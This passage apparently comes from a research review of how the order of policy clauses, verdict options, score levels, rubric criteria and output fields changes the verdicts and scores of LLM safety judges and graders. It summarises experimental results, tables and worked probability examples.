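GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in its family, had no excess flips under any of the equivalent rewrites of the policy. Switching from a strict version of the policy to a lenient one changed 118 of its 200 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe, so the policy's content did affect its verdicts. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to how a policy is arranged.

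This is weak evidence that they have no order effects at all. GPT-5.6-sol's rerun baseline was 6.3%, so 200 texts are too few to detect an excess of a few points reliably. With a noisy judge, subtracting only the original prompt's baseline can also hide a real effect. Most importantly, the experiment never shuffled the six kinds of unsafe behaviour.

Weng and colleagues combine several measures into a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

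score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U]).

E is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. D is the share of flips that go from unsafe to safe when a strict policy becomes lenient, and it should be close to 1. U is the share of all flips that occur under equivalent rewrites in clear cases, where strict and lenient human labels agree.

The score is a poor measure of order effects because U includes flips that would have happened without any rewriting. GPT-5.6-sol has no excess flips and a perfect D, but its U is 31%, which lowers its score to 0.54, or "fragile". Suppose a judge's flips were all due to chance and spread evenly over the five rewrites and the labelled cases. Three of the five rewrites count as equivalent, and 100 of the 150 labelled cases in GPT-5.6-sol's sample are clear, so U would be 3/5 × 2/3, or 40%. This judge would score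 only 0.4 even though rewriting didn't affect its verdicts. The excess flip rate alone is easier to interpret than the score.

The excess flip rates under equivalent rewrites were similar for clear cases and for ambiguous ones, where human labels disagree. They were 3.3 points for clear cases and 4.0 for ambiguous cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7 and 3.3 with DeepSeek-V3.2. This may be because a case that is clear to people can still be borderline for a particular judge. Different judges also tended to flip on different cases, which fits this explanation. Since order effects should appear mainly in borderline texts, test sets should include texts near each judge's own cut-off. Human disagreement isn't a reliable way to find those texts.

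### Swapping "flag" and "do not flag"

The order of the verdicts can matter far more than the order of clauses, at least for some small models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked four models to choose (A) to flag a text or (B) not to flag it, then swapped the two letters. The texts came from three sets: XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous as well as harmful ones; Ethics, which describes moral and immoral actions; and WildGuard, which includes attempts to trick a model.

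The table shows six of the twelve combinations. A false alarm is a harmless text that the model flagged, and a miss is a harmful text that it didn't flag.

| Model and texts | False alarms: original | False alarms: swapped | Misses: original | Misses: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% | 4% | 6% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25% | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% | 73% | 80% | 2% |
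| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5% | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | 12% | 20% | 47% | 25% |

In the first four rows, the main type of error reversed. Gemma-2-9B went from flagging too many of the Ethics texts to missing almost half of the harmful ones. Rewording the instructions without changing the order reversed the main error in only one of the twelve combinations. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because error rates in Hu's runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

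Overall accuracy can hide even a complete reversal in the kind of error a model makes. For OLMo-2-7B on Ethics, one prompt would let most harmful texts through and the other would block most harmless ones, yet the average of the false-alarm and miss rates was nearly the same, at 41.5% with the original letters and 37.5% with the swapped ones.

The direction of the bias differed between models. Gemma-2-9B flagged less when flagging became option B, while OLMo-2-7B flagged much more on Ethics and WildGuard. Hu attributes the reversals to a bias towards an answer's position, but a preference for the letter A or B could produce the same pattern. These results concern the choice between two verdicts, not the order of hazard categories. The models are also small and, by late 2026, old. A deployer can avoid the letters by having the judge answer "safe" or "unsafe", though the prompt still has to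 mention one of those words first.

### Reordering an agent's options

One experiment on newer models found that reordering the options had mostly small effects. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which someone had already taken three harmful actions, then had them choose among four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. To check for position bias, Rodríguez Salgado reran five models with the options in three other orders. This is indirect evidence about hazard lists because the models were choosing an action rather than judging a text.

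In the control, reordering changed the share of unsafe choices by at most 7 points when the prompt told models to stay consistent with the earlier actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 98% to 91%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's stayed at 100%. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost never chose unsafe actions, whatever the order, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's share fell 29 points, from 76% to 47%.

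Several of the changes may be small because the choices were one-sided, since a moderate position bias barely shows when a model is nearly certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an order effect where its choices were mixed and none where they were unanimous. Qwen 3.6 Flash fits this explanation less well, since its unsafe share under the consistency prompt was near the middle and moved only from 55% to 50%. These are changes in totals averaged over three orders, so they could hide individual choices that changed in opposite directions.

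The experiment was mainly meant to show that position bias didn't cause the large effect of the consistency prompt, and the results support that. They don't show that order has no effect on current models. A null result on hazard lists would need the same scrutiny, starting with how many verdicts were close enough for a change in order to flip them.

### Order compared with wording

The size of these effects can be compared with the effect of changing a prompt's wording. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all using the same definition of harm. The judge assessed six models' replies to 400 harmful requests, and Zhang compared the share of replies it labeled harmful under each prompt.

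For replies from DeepSeek V3, the share ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Prompts that differed only in phrasing still produced gaps of up to 20.1 points. For replies from GPT-4.1, the widest gap across all twelve prompts was only 2.1 points. Zhang had no human labels for the disputed replies, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

These gaps aren't directly comparable with the 7.4-point fall in DynaGuard-8B's accuracy, though they look much larger. Zhang's figure is the gap between the most extreme of twelve prompts, for the model whose replies were most affected. Two of those prompts picked at random differ by about 10 points on average for the same replies. Li and colleagues compared one order with an average over a few others, and measured accuracy instead of the share of harmful verdicts. On current evidence, changing the order of rules may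 matter less than rephrasing the prompt, but not necessarily by much.

Even irrelevant text can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added details such as a version number and a review date to their policy, the four smaller judges flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts, before subtracting the rerun baseline. Most of these flips went from safe to unsafe. An experiment on order should therefore keep everything else in the prompt identical, including headings and numbering.

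How much a judge's verdicts vary also depends on the kind of harm. In Zhang's experiment, the share of copyright replies that the judge called harmful varied by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts. The share for harassment didn't vary, because the judge never called any of those replies harmful. Copyright cases often involve disputed questions, such as whether a close paraphrase counts as copying. An order test that used only the harassment replies would probably find no effect, while one that used only the copyright replies could make the same judge look very unstable.

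## Does the order of criteria and score levels change rubric scores?

Reordering the criteria or score levels in a rubric changes the scores given by nearly every judge tested this way. When a rubric lists five score levels, a judge can choose the level in one position up to 39% of the time, compared with 20% if its choices were spread evenly. A criterion's average score can shift by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. These experiments are better controlled than those on safety policies, because the best of them used 8 to 12 balanced orders of each rubric. But the judges were grading the quality of stories, summaries and chat answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about hazard lists.

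### A score as a multiple-choice answer

Even when a judge scores a single text, the prompt usually describes each score on its own line, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", and the judge picks the line that fits best. Scoring is therefore a multiple-choice question with five options, and the judge could favour an option because of its place in the list.

This bias is hard to notice in ordinary use, because the levels nearly always run from 1 to 5. If a judge gives many 4s, the texts may be good, the judge may favour the number 4, or it may favour the fourth position in the list. Judges do seem to favour some scores. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 rate 597 clock drawings from 0 to 5. Doctors use such drawings to screen for cognitive impairment. The set had about 100 drawings at each score, but the models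 gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. A tendency to avoid extreme scores could hide a bias towards the ends of the list, because the extreme scores are normally there.

Xu and colleagues separated the effect of a score's position from the effect of the score itself by using ten balanced orders of a five-point scale, in which each score appears twice in every position. A judge that gives every text a 4 regardless of order would choose each position exactly 20% of the time, so the shares differ from 20% only if position affects the judge. Each score's description keeps its number when it moves.

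### Which positions judges favour

Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as judges. Each judge scored 320 chatbot answers from each of two datasets, MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench. It also scored 96 stories on six criteria (HANNA) and 400 news summaries on four (SummEval), one criterion at a time. Counting each criterion separately, each judge scored 2,816 items in each of the ten orders, for a total of 28,160 scores.

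GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it up to 27.8% of the time on one dataset. Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, choosing it up to 31.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose positions almost evenly. In the logit model, position had a significant effect in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset, all except GPT-OSS-120B on HANNA.

An earlier version of the paper tested a different group of judges, including GPT-4.1 and two Qwen3 models, and all of them favoured the first position. Qwen3-8B chose it 30% to 39% of the time. The results for Gemma-3-27B show that primacy is not a general rule for rubric scoring, although the earlier results alone would have suggested that it was.

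These percentages understate how much position matters when two levels fit a text about equally well. In the logit model, the position effects have a standard deviation of 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. A position one standard deviation better than another thus roughly doubles a level's odds (e⁰·⁷² ≈ 2), which can easily decide such a case. For GPT-OSS-120B, the standard deviation is 0.15, which raises the odds by only 16%.

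The earlier version also included a rerun baseline. Each judge scored every text ten times with the same order and ten times with different orders. For GPT-4.1 on HANNA, the typical standard deviation of a text's ten scores was 0.20 with the same order and 0.48 with different orders. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.12 to 0.59, so most of the variation came from reordering. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first, at a temperature of 0.3, the figures were 0.50 and 0.55, so most of the variation was chance. Without reruns, researchers could easily have mistaken it for an order effect.

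### The number of levels, temperature and reasoning

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with scales of two, three and nine levels. The table gives Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no position bias) to 1.

| Scale | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| 3 levels | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
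| 5 levels | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
| 9 levels | 0.220 | 0.158 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.022 |

They conclude that three or five levels tend to produce the least bias. This is true of the Qwen and Gemma judges, but GPT-OSS-20B was most biased with five levels. The nine-level figures are averages over only two of the four datasets, so they aren't fully comparable with the rest.

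The two-level row is the most relevant to moderation, because "safe or unsafe" is also a choice between two options. With two levels, V equals the difference between how often the model chose each position. Gemma-3-27B's V of 0.172 means it chose one position about 59% of the time and the other about 41%, averaged over the datasets. GPT-OSS-20B's split was about 52% to 48%.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the bias of any of the six judges. More reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias either. On HANNA, GPT-OSS-20B's chi-square statistic fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. With 5,760 scores at each setting, V was about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.05, so medium effort roughly halved the bias and high effort didn't reduce it further.

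Eight of the ten orders list the scores out of sequence, such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. Real prompts rarely do this, and some of the measured bias may come from the scrambling itself. If Gemma-3-27B's preference also applies to scales in ascending or descending order, the model should give higher scores when the list ends with 5 and lower scores when it ends with 1.

### Reversing the scale and renaming the scores

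Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed an intact scale and also tried its levels in random order. In another test, they kept the usual order but replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. Five judges scored texts at temperature 0. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 model-written answers that people had also rated.

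| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Levels in random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Reversing the scale changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points, or about 1.2 points per changed score, so most of the scores that changed moved by a single level.

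Li and colleagues didn't rerun the original prompt, so some of the changes are due to chance. Their judges write feedback before the score, which gives small differences more opportunity to grow. The Roman numerals are a rough comparison because they change the prompt without changing the order. For four of the judges, the share of scores that changed was 5 to 13 percentage points higher with the reversed scale than with Roman numerals. For Qwen3-32B, it was about the same. The numerals may have their own effect, so this isn't a true baseline, but it suggests that order explains much less than the full 24% to 46%.

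Reversing the scale often improved the judges' scoring. On BiGGen Bench, all five judges' scores correlated more closely with human ratings when the levels ran from 5 to 1. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.567 to 0.584 and Mistral Small's from 0.507 to 0.538. On FLASK, the other dataset with human ratings, three of the five judges improved. On MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, reversal improved only three of ten correlations.

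The correct scores for those last two datasets came from GPT-4.1 instead of people. If GPT-4.1 saw the levels in the usual order, its scores may share the order effects in the judges' scores under that order. Reversing the scale would then lower the agreement even if it made the judges more accurate. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation. Xu and colleagues left both datasets out of their comparisons with human ratings because of this risk.

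In Li and colleagues' tests, random orders generally hurt the smaller judges but improved GPT-4o's correlation on three of the four datasets. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.595 with a random order, higher than with the reversed scale. Li and colleagues advise against random orders, which they say tend to make all the judges less accurate, but their GPT-4o results don't fit this.

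### The order of the criteria

Many prompts ask for scores on several criteria at once, and the order of those criteria can vary too. Xu and colleagues gave their six judges a list of criteria, each with a short description, and told them to "evaluate in this order". For each criterion, the judges wrote one line with a score from 1 to 5 and no explanation. HANNA's six criteria, such as coherence, surprise and engagement, appeared in 12 balanced orders, and SummEval's four criteria appeared in 8.

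Position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 Friedman tests, one for each judge and criterion, when chance alone would produce about three. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap for a single criterion was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same judge scored engagement 0.52 points above its average when the criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

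Chance contributes little to these gaps. Each position on HANNA has 192 scores per criterion. If a story's scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the gap across six positions would average about 0.09 points.

A judge that is stable when the score levels are reordered can still be sensitive to the order of the criteria. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference among score positions, yet its criterion scores had average gaps of 0.25 and 0.30 points when the criteria were reordered. A developer who has tested only the order of the score levels therefore knows little about the effect of criterion order.

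The experiment can't show how criterion order affects scores, because the order of criteria in the prompt and the order of scores in the answer changed together. When engagement is listed first, the judge also scores it first. When it is listed fourth, the judge's input already contains three scores, which may influence the next one. The effect could come from reading the criterion early, scoring it early, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one order while keeping the other fixed.

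Tests of other judges provide some evidence that criterion order affects scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reversed the criterion order for several scoring methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. Reordering or rewording the rubric tended to shift scores more for methods that relied directly on its text than for methods that adjusted the scores afterwards. The difference was smaller for short, clear rubrics. The Collective Intelligence Project also found that clarity scores dropped slightly when judges assessed clarity last.

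Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt removes the list of criteria. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared this with scoring all criteria together, using GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to grade student essays. For one argumentative essay task, separate prompts improved agreement with human graders on four of five criteria for each model. The improvements were small, at most 0.05 on Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o's agreement on spelling and grammar conventions fell by 0.03.

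Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt changes more than order, because the judge no longer sees the other criteria. But separate prompts are useful for testing because criterion order can't affect their scores. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses them this way, checking how closely a judge's verdicts on several criteria together match its verdicts on each one alone.

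### When order changes the winner

Developers often use rubric scores to choose the best of several answers, so a small shift in scores matters if it changes which answer ranks highest. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, first using scores with the score levels always in the usual order, then using scores averaged over balanced orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.65 to 0.85.

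Ties could account for much of this. A fixed order at temperature 0 produces mostly whole-number scores, so several answers often share the top score. Averaging over different orders produces fractions, which break the ties. Suppose four answers score 4, 4, 4 and 3 with the usual order and average 4.1, 4.3, 3.9 and 3.2 over ten orders. If ties go to the first answer, it ranks top with the usual order, and the second answer ranks top after averaging. The top answer has changed, but no answer has overtaken one that scored higher with the usual order.

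Ties are common with prompts like the one Xu and colleagues used. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score each answer in a pair separately with a closely related five-point prompt. They counted how often the answer that GPT-4 preferred scored strictly higher, and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between these figures is the share of ties, which ranged from 42% to 69%. Ties are also common on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When it scored four answers, the top one almost always tied with another. Two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions, which probably made ties more common.

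A simple calculation shows how large the inflation could be. Suppose a judge gives each of four answers a 5 with probability 30%, a 4 with probability 55% and a 3 with probability 15%, independently of the others. Any two answers then tie 42% of the time, which is at the low end of the range that Girrbach and colleagues found. At least two answers share the top score on 58% of prompts. If averaging picks a winner at random from the answers tied for the top score, the top answer changes on 34% of prompts, even though no strict preference has reversed.

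Kendall's τ has the same weakness. If one answer scores 5 and three score 4, and averaging separates the three but keeps the first answer on top, no pair of answers reverses order. The usual version of τ for tied data is still only 0.71, which is within the range that Xu and colleagues report.

The differences between judges also fit this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest position bias, but its top answer changed on 32% of prompts, averaged over the three datasets, compared with 25% for Gemma-3-27B, which had the strongest bias. Xu and colleagues attribute this to variation in individual scores, which doesn't depend on the average direction of the bias, but ties would produce the same pattern.

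Answers with tied scores can still differ in quality. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare tied answers directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, and was right in 78.5% of the cases where the reference scores differed. Averaging may therefore pick a better answer by separating answers that would get the same whole-number score. Xu and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they raised the temperature for Qwen3.5-9B. Averaging its varied scores produced finer distinctions, which raised its correlation with human ratings on HANNA from 0.22 to 0.31, although its position bias stayed the same.

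So the 15% to 41% fairly measures how often a developer would select a different answer, but it probably overstates how often order reverses a judge's preference, because it includes cases where the answers were tied under the usual order. Counting only the prompts where the new winner had scored lower under that order would remove those ties.

### From quality scores to harm verdicts

The results on score levels apply most directly to severity ratings, which use the same kind of scale. A changed rating alters a moderation decision only if it crosses the cut-off. Suppose reversing a five-point scale changes 24% of ratings, all by one level and spread evenly across the four boundaries between levels. A system that blocks everything rated 4 or 5 would change its decision on 6% of texts. The share could be much higher if most ratings are near the cut-off.

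Criterion order is the closest parallel to the order of hazard categories, especially when the judge has to write an answer for each one. But every story has some degree of coherence and engagement, so order could shift any of those scores, whereas most hazard categories plainly don't apply to a given text. A judge reading the message about the guitar should be almost certain that it doesn't involve weapons, wherever weapons appears in the list. Order could therefore have a smaller average effect on hazard answers, even if it affects a doubtful category such as Privacy just as much.

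Quality rubrics and hazard checklists also combine answers differently. A shift in one quality score changes the average, but a moderation system usually calls a text unsafe if any category applies. If the judge's answer on Privacy changes from yes to no, the verdict becomes safe if Privacy was the only yes, but stays unsafe if the judge also said yes to Harassment.

None of these rubric studies shuffled criteria for the strongest current models. Among the safety judges that Weng and colleagues tested, the largest had no excess flips after rearranging the policy's wording, so the best judges may have smaller gaps than those measured here. A direct test could reuse the criterion experiment's design, replacing quality criteria with hazard categories and scores with the judge's probability of "yes". Recording probabilities would reveal shifts on doubtful categories that are too small to change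 a yes to a no.

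## Does the order of the answers in the output matter?

The order in which a judge writes several answers in one output can change its verdict, because earlier answers can affect later ones. Older models seem to show this effect when they give several scores at once. Results for newer models are mixed, and whether the reasons come before or after the verdict often makes little difference to accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from grading, multiple-choice tests and a legal rating task. Research on moderation shows what guard models have to write and which harms they miss, but it hasn't varied the order of their answers.

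### How one answer becomes input to the next

Suppose the judge in the guitar example has to answer yes or no for each category. Once it has written "Harassment: yes", those words are part of its input and can influence its answer on Privacy. It can't go back and change them, and by the time it reaches the verdict, its input contains all four answers.

This influence isn't necessarily an order effect. Harassment and privacy violations often occur together, so a good judge should be more likely to say yes to one after saying yes to the other. Suppose these are a judge's probabilities for the guitar message:

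| | Privacy: yes | Privacy: no |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment: yes | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Harassment: no | 0.15 | 0.40 |

If the judge draws its answers at random according to this table, it says yes to both categories 40% of the time, whichever it answers first. In general, order makes no difference to the probability of two yeses if

P(Harassment) × P(Privacy, given Harassment) = P(Privacy) × P(Harassment, given Privacy).

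A language model need not satisfy this equation, because it computes the two sides from different texts. Any difference between the two sides is an order effect.

Even a judge that satisfies the equation can give different verdicts depending on the order at temperature 0, where it always writes the more probable answer. If it starts with Harassment, "no" is more probable, at 0.55. Given that "no", the probability of a "yes" for Privacy is 0.15 / 0.55, or 0.27, so the judge writes "no" again. If it starts with Privacy, "yes" is more probable, at 0.55. The probability of a "yes" for Harassment is then 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73, so the judge writes "yes" again. Assuming the other two categories get a "no", the judge rates the message safe if it starts with Harassment and unsafe if it starts with Privacy.

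### Four scores in one output

The best-known evidence comes from two models that are now old. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. Squared, these correlations mean that one score accounts for about 96% of the variation in the other for GPT-4, and about 10% for people.

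The correlation doesn't prove that the coherence score caused the consistency score. GPT-4 may have had one overall impression of each summary, which would make its scores similar even in separate prompts. Good texts also tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore removed the effect of overall essay quality before measuring how similar each judge's scores for different traits were. The remaining correlation averaged 0.264 across 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For the same human raters, it ranged from 0 to 0.26 or from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on how essay quality was estimated. Comparing such figures across studies is therefore a poor way to tell whether models or people keep their judgments more separate.

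Stureborg and colleagues tested order more directly with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which again gave all four scores in one output. They varied the position of coherence and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model's coherence scores agreed with those of experts. Agreement was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The decline is small and slightly uneven, but it fits the idea that earlier scores interfere with later ones. The newer judges that Xu and colleagues tested also scored criteria differently depending on their position, but in that test the order of the criteria in the prompt changed too.

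More recently, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did, and much more sharply than crowd workers, so near-identical scores are evidently not inevitable. This doesn't rule out carryover, however, because a judge can keep its criteria as distinct as experts do on average and still give a criterion a lower score when it comes later.

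### Adding an earlier judgment

Another way to look for carryover is to add an earlier answer while keeping the evidence the same. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) did this in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, using six simplified versions of real Polish criminal cases, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The models always gave a rating at the end, and in half of the conditions they also gave one after the first part. Each model completed 720 trials. The human ratings come from an earlier experiment with Polish legal professionals and lay people.

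| Evidence and ratings | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt first, one rating | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Guilt first, two ratings | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Innocence first, one rating | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| Innocence first, two ratings | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

The figures are averages of the final rating. People and both models gave higher ratings when the evidence of guilt came last, which is a recency effect. The effect was smallest in GPT-5.2.

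The extra rating raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. It raised GPT-5.2's by 0.33 points when the evidence of innocence came first and made almost no difference in the other order. In people, it strengthened the effect of whichever evidence came last.

GPT-4o's final rating rose in both orders when the extra rating was added, which doesn't fit the idea that a judge sticks to its first answer. If it did, the extra rating should have raised the final rating when the evidence of guilt came first and lowered it when the evidence of innocence came first. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the number the model wrote, because the extra step added a question as well as an answer. Armstrong avoided this problem by changing only the earlier answer.

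A moderation system has a similar structure if it prompts a model for a quick risk rating and then, in the same conversation, for a final verdict. The legal results suggest that the quick rating could affect the verdict, especially in an older model. Bessis and colleagues also told the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their ratings, but these instructions had limited and inconsistent effects. For GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully worked best, reducing the effect of evidence order by 0.32 points.

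### Verdict first, categories first, or one category only

Guard models differ in what they write first. Llama Guard and Nemotron write the verdict and then the violated categories. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to write its reasoning, then "safe" or "unsafe", and then a single category. Their training reward multiplies a score for correct labels by a format score that is zero if the parts come in the wrong order, so correct labels in the wrong order get no reward.

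If the verdict comes first, a judge that has written "unsafe" must then name a category, even if none fits well, while one that has written "safe" does not need to consider the categories further. If the categories come first, a doubtful category can determine the verdict, because once the judge has named Harassment, "safe" would contradict it.

Requiring a yes or no for every category makes it harder to skip one, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly answering yes on each of 24 categories, independent of its other answers, and flags a text as unsafe if any answer is yes. It would flag 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, of harmless texts. Carryover from earlier answers could lower or raise this figure, depending on whether a run of "no" answers makes another "no" more or less likely.

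Asking only for the most relevant category loses information when harms overlap. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models find every violation in a text. Of its 980 unsafe texts, 81% contain more than one violation. The published counts for the 12 labels add up to 1,904, or nearly two per unsafe text. A judge that named one correct category for each unsafe text would therefore miss almost half of the labels.

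Models also missed violations when they could name several. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1, which counts every label equally and so depends mostly on common categories such as insults. It scored 0.54 on macro-F1, which gives rare categories such as drug abuse the same weight as common ones. Dong and colleagues found this pattern across more than 20 models, which tended to flag the dominant violation and miss the rarer ones that occurred with it.

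A judge may miss categories because it stops listing them once it has written one, such as "insult", that is enough to call the text unsafe. People similarly mark fewer items when they only have to tick what applies. But the models may also be worse at recognising rare harms, and the test didn't vary the order of the categories or the answers. Asking about each missed category in a separate prompt would help to tell these explanations apart. If the judge then answers yes, it can recognise the harm but left it off the list.

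The guard model AdaGuard writes an analysis, then lists the violated rules. The list must follow the order of the policy, so each set of violations has only one correct answer, whereas three violated rules could otherwise be listed in six orders. Shuffling the policy therefore also changes the order of the answers.

If a judge writes rule 7 and then detects a violation of rule 3, it can't add rule 3 without breaking the order this format requires. The training reward that Feng and colleagues designed is still higher if the judge adds it. When the correct answer is "3, 7", the answer "7, 3" gets a base reward of 0.875, while "7" alone gets about 0.33.

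### Reasons before or after the verdict

Prompt writers often ask a model for its reasons before its verdict, so that it can base the verdict on those reasons rather than merely use them to defend it. Experiments only partly support this practice.

In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) gave four models the same multiple-choice questions with instructions to answer first or to reason first. Depending on the model and the test, the two answers matched on 66% to 90% of questions. Xie didn't measure how often answers changed when the same prompt ran twice, so some of the mismatches are probably due to chance. Neither order was always better. When Llama-3.1-70B reasoned first, it scored higher on MMLU (82.1% versus 76.4%) but lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (65.6% versus 69.0%).

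Reasoning before answering can lead a model to a wrong answer. On a TruthfulQA question about when to watch out for vampires, a Claude model chose the correct option, that vampires aren't real, when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it went through the traditional stories about vampires and chose a wrong option. A moderation judge could similarly reason its way to a far-fetched threat while analysing a harmless message.

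Later tests found small differences too. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) had models check factual claims. Qwen3-8B was right 89.5% of the time with the verdict first and 88.0% with the justification first, while Llama 3.1 8B did better with the justification first (72.5%) than with the verdict first (69.7%). The experiment also included LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in words across the whole answer instead of writing from left to right. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, whichever order the prompt specified, and filled in most of the justification afterwards.

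An ordinary model's answer may also be fixed before it writes out its reasons. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues that checked for this with early-answering tests. On questions that mainly required knowledge, the answer was often already fixed, and the models wrote reasoning to fit it. So writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they determine the verdict.

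Whether an explanation helps also depends on the judge and the difficulty of the comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained their verdict before giving it with judges that gave only the verdict. On easy comparisons, judgments were generally less consistent without the explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models were often less consistent without it too, but a few of the strongest models stayed the same or improved slightly.

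Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, even found an advantage for putting the verdict first. Their judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met the criteria in a rubric, and wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. One explanation is that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a majority vote of three larger models, which could share some of the judges' mistakes.

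In seven of eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of better judgment, but we'd also expect it if the judge wrote the critique to fit a verdict it had already given, so the agreement alone doesn't show whether the reasons led to the verdict.

Many current models reason at length before their visible answer begins, so a "verdict first" format puts the verdict first only in the part that the user sees. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested several structured formats on mathematical problems and found that performance recovered whenever a model could reason freely before filling in the required fields. Models with capacity to spare lost no performance from the format in the first place. Field order may therefore matter most for small guard models that have to answer immediately.

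### Reading only the first word

Some systems save time by reading a judge's verdict from the probabilities of its first token. This can create what looks like a large order effect. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested judges that choose the better of two answers. Three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Reading a verdict from the first token anyway on those pairs mostly gave whichever answer came first in the prompt.

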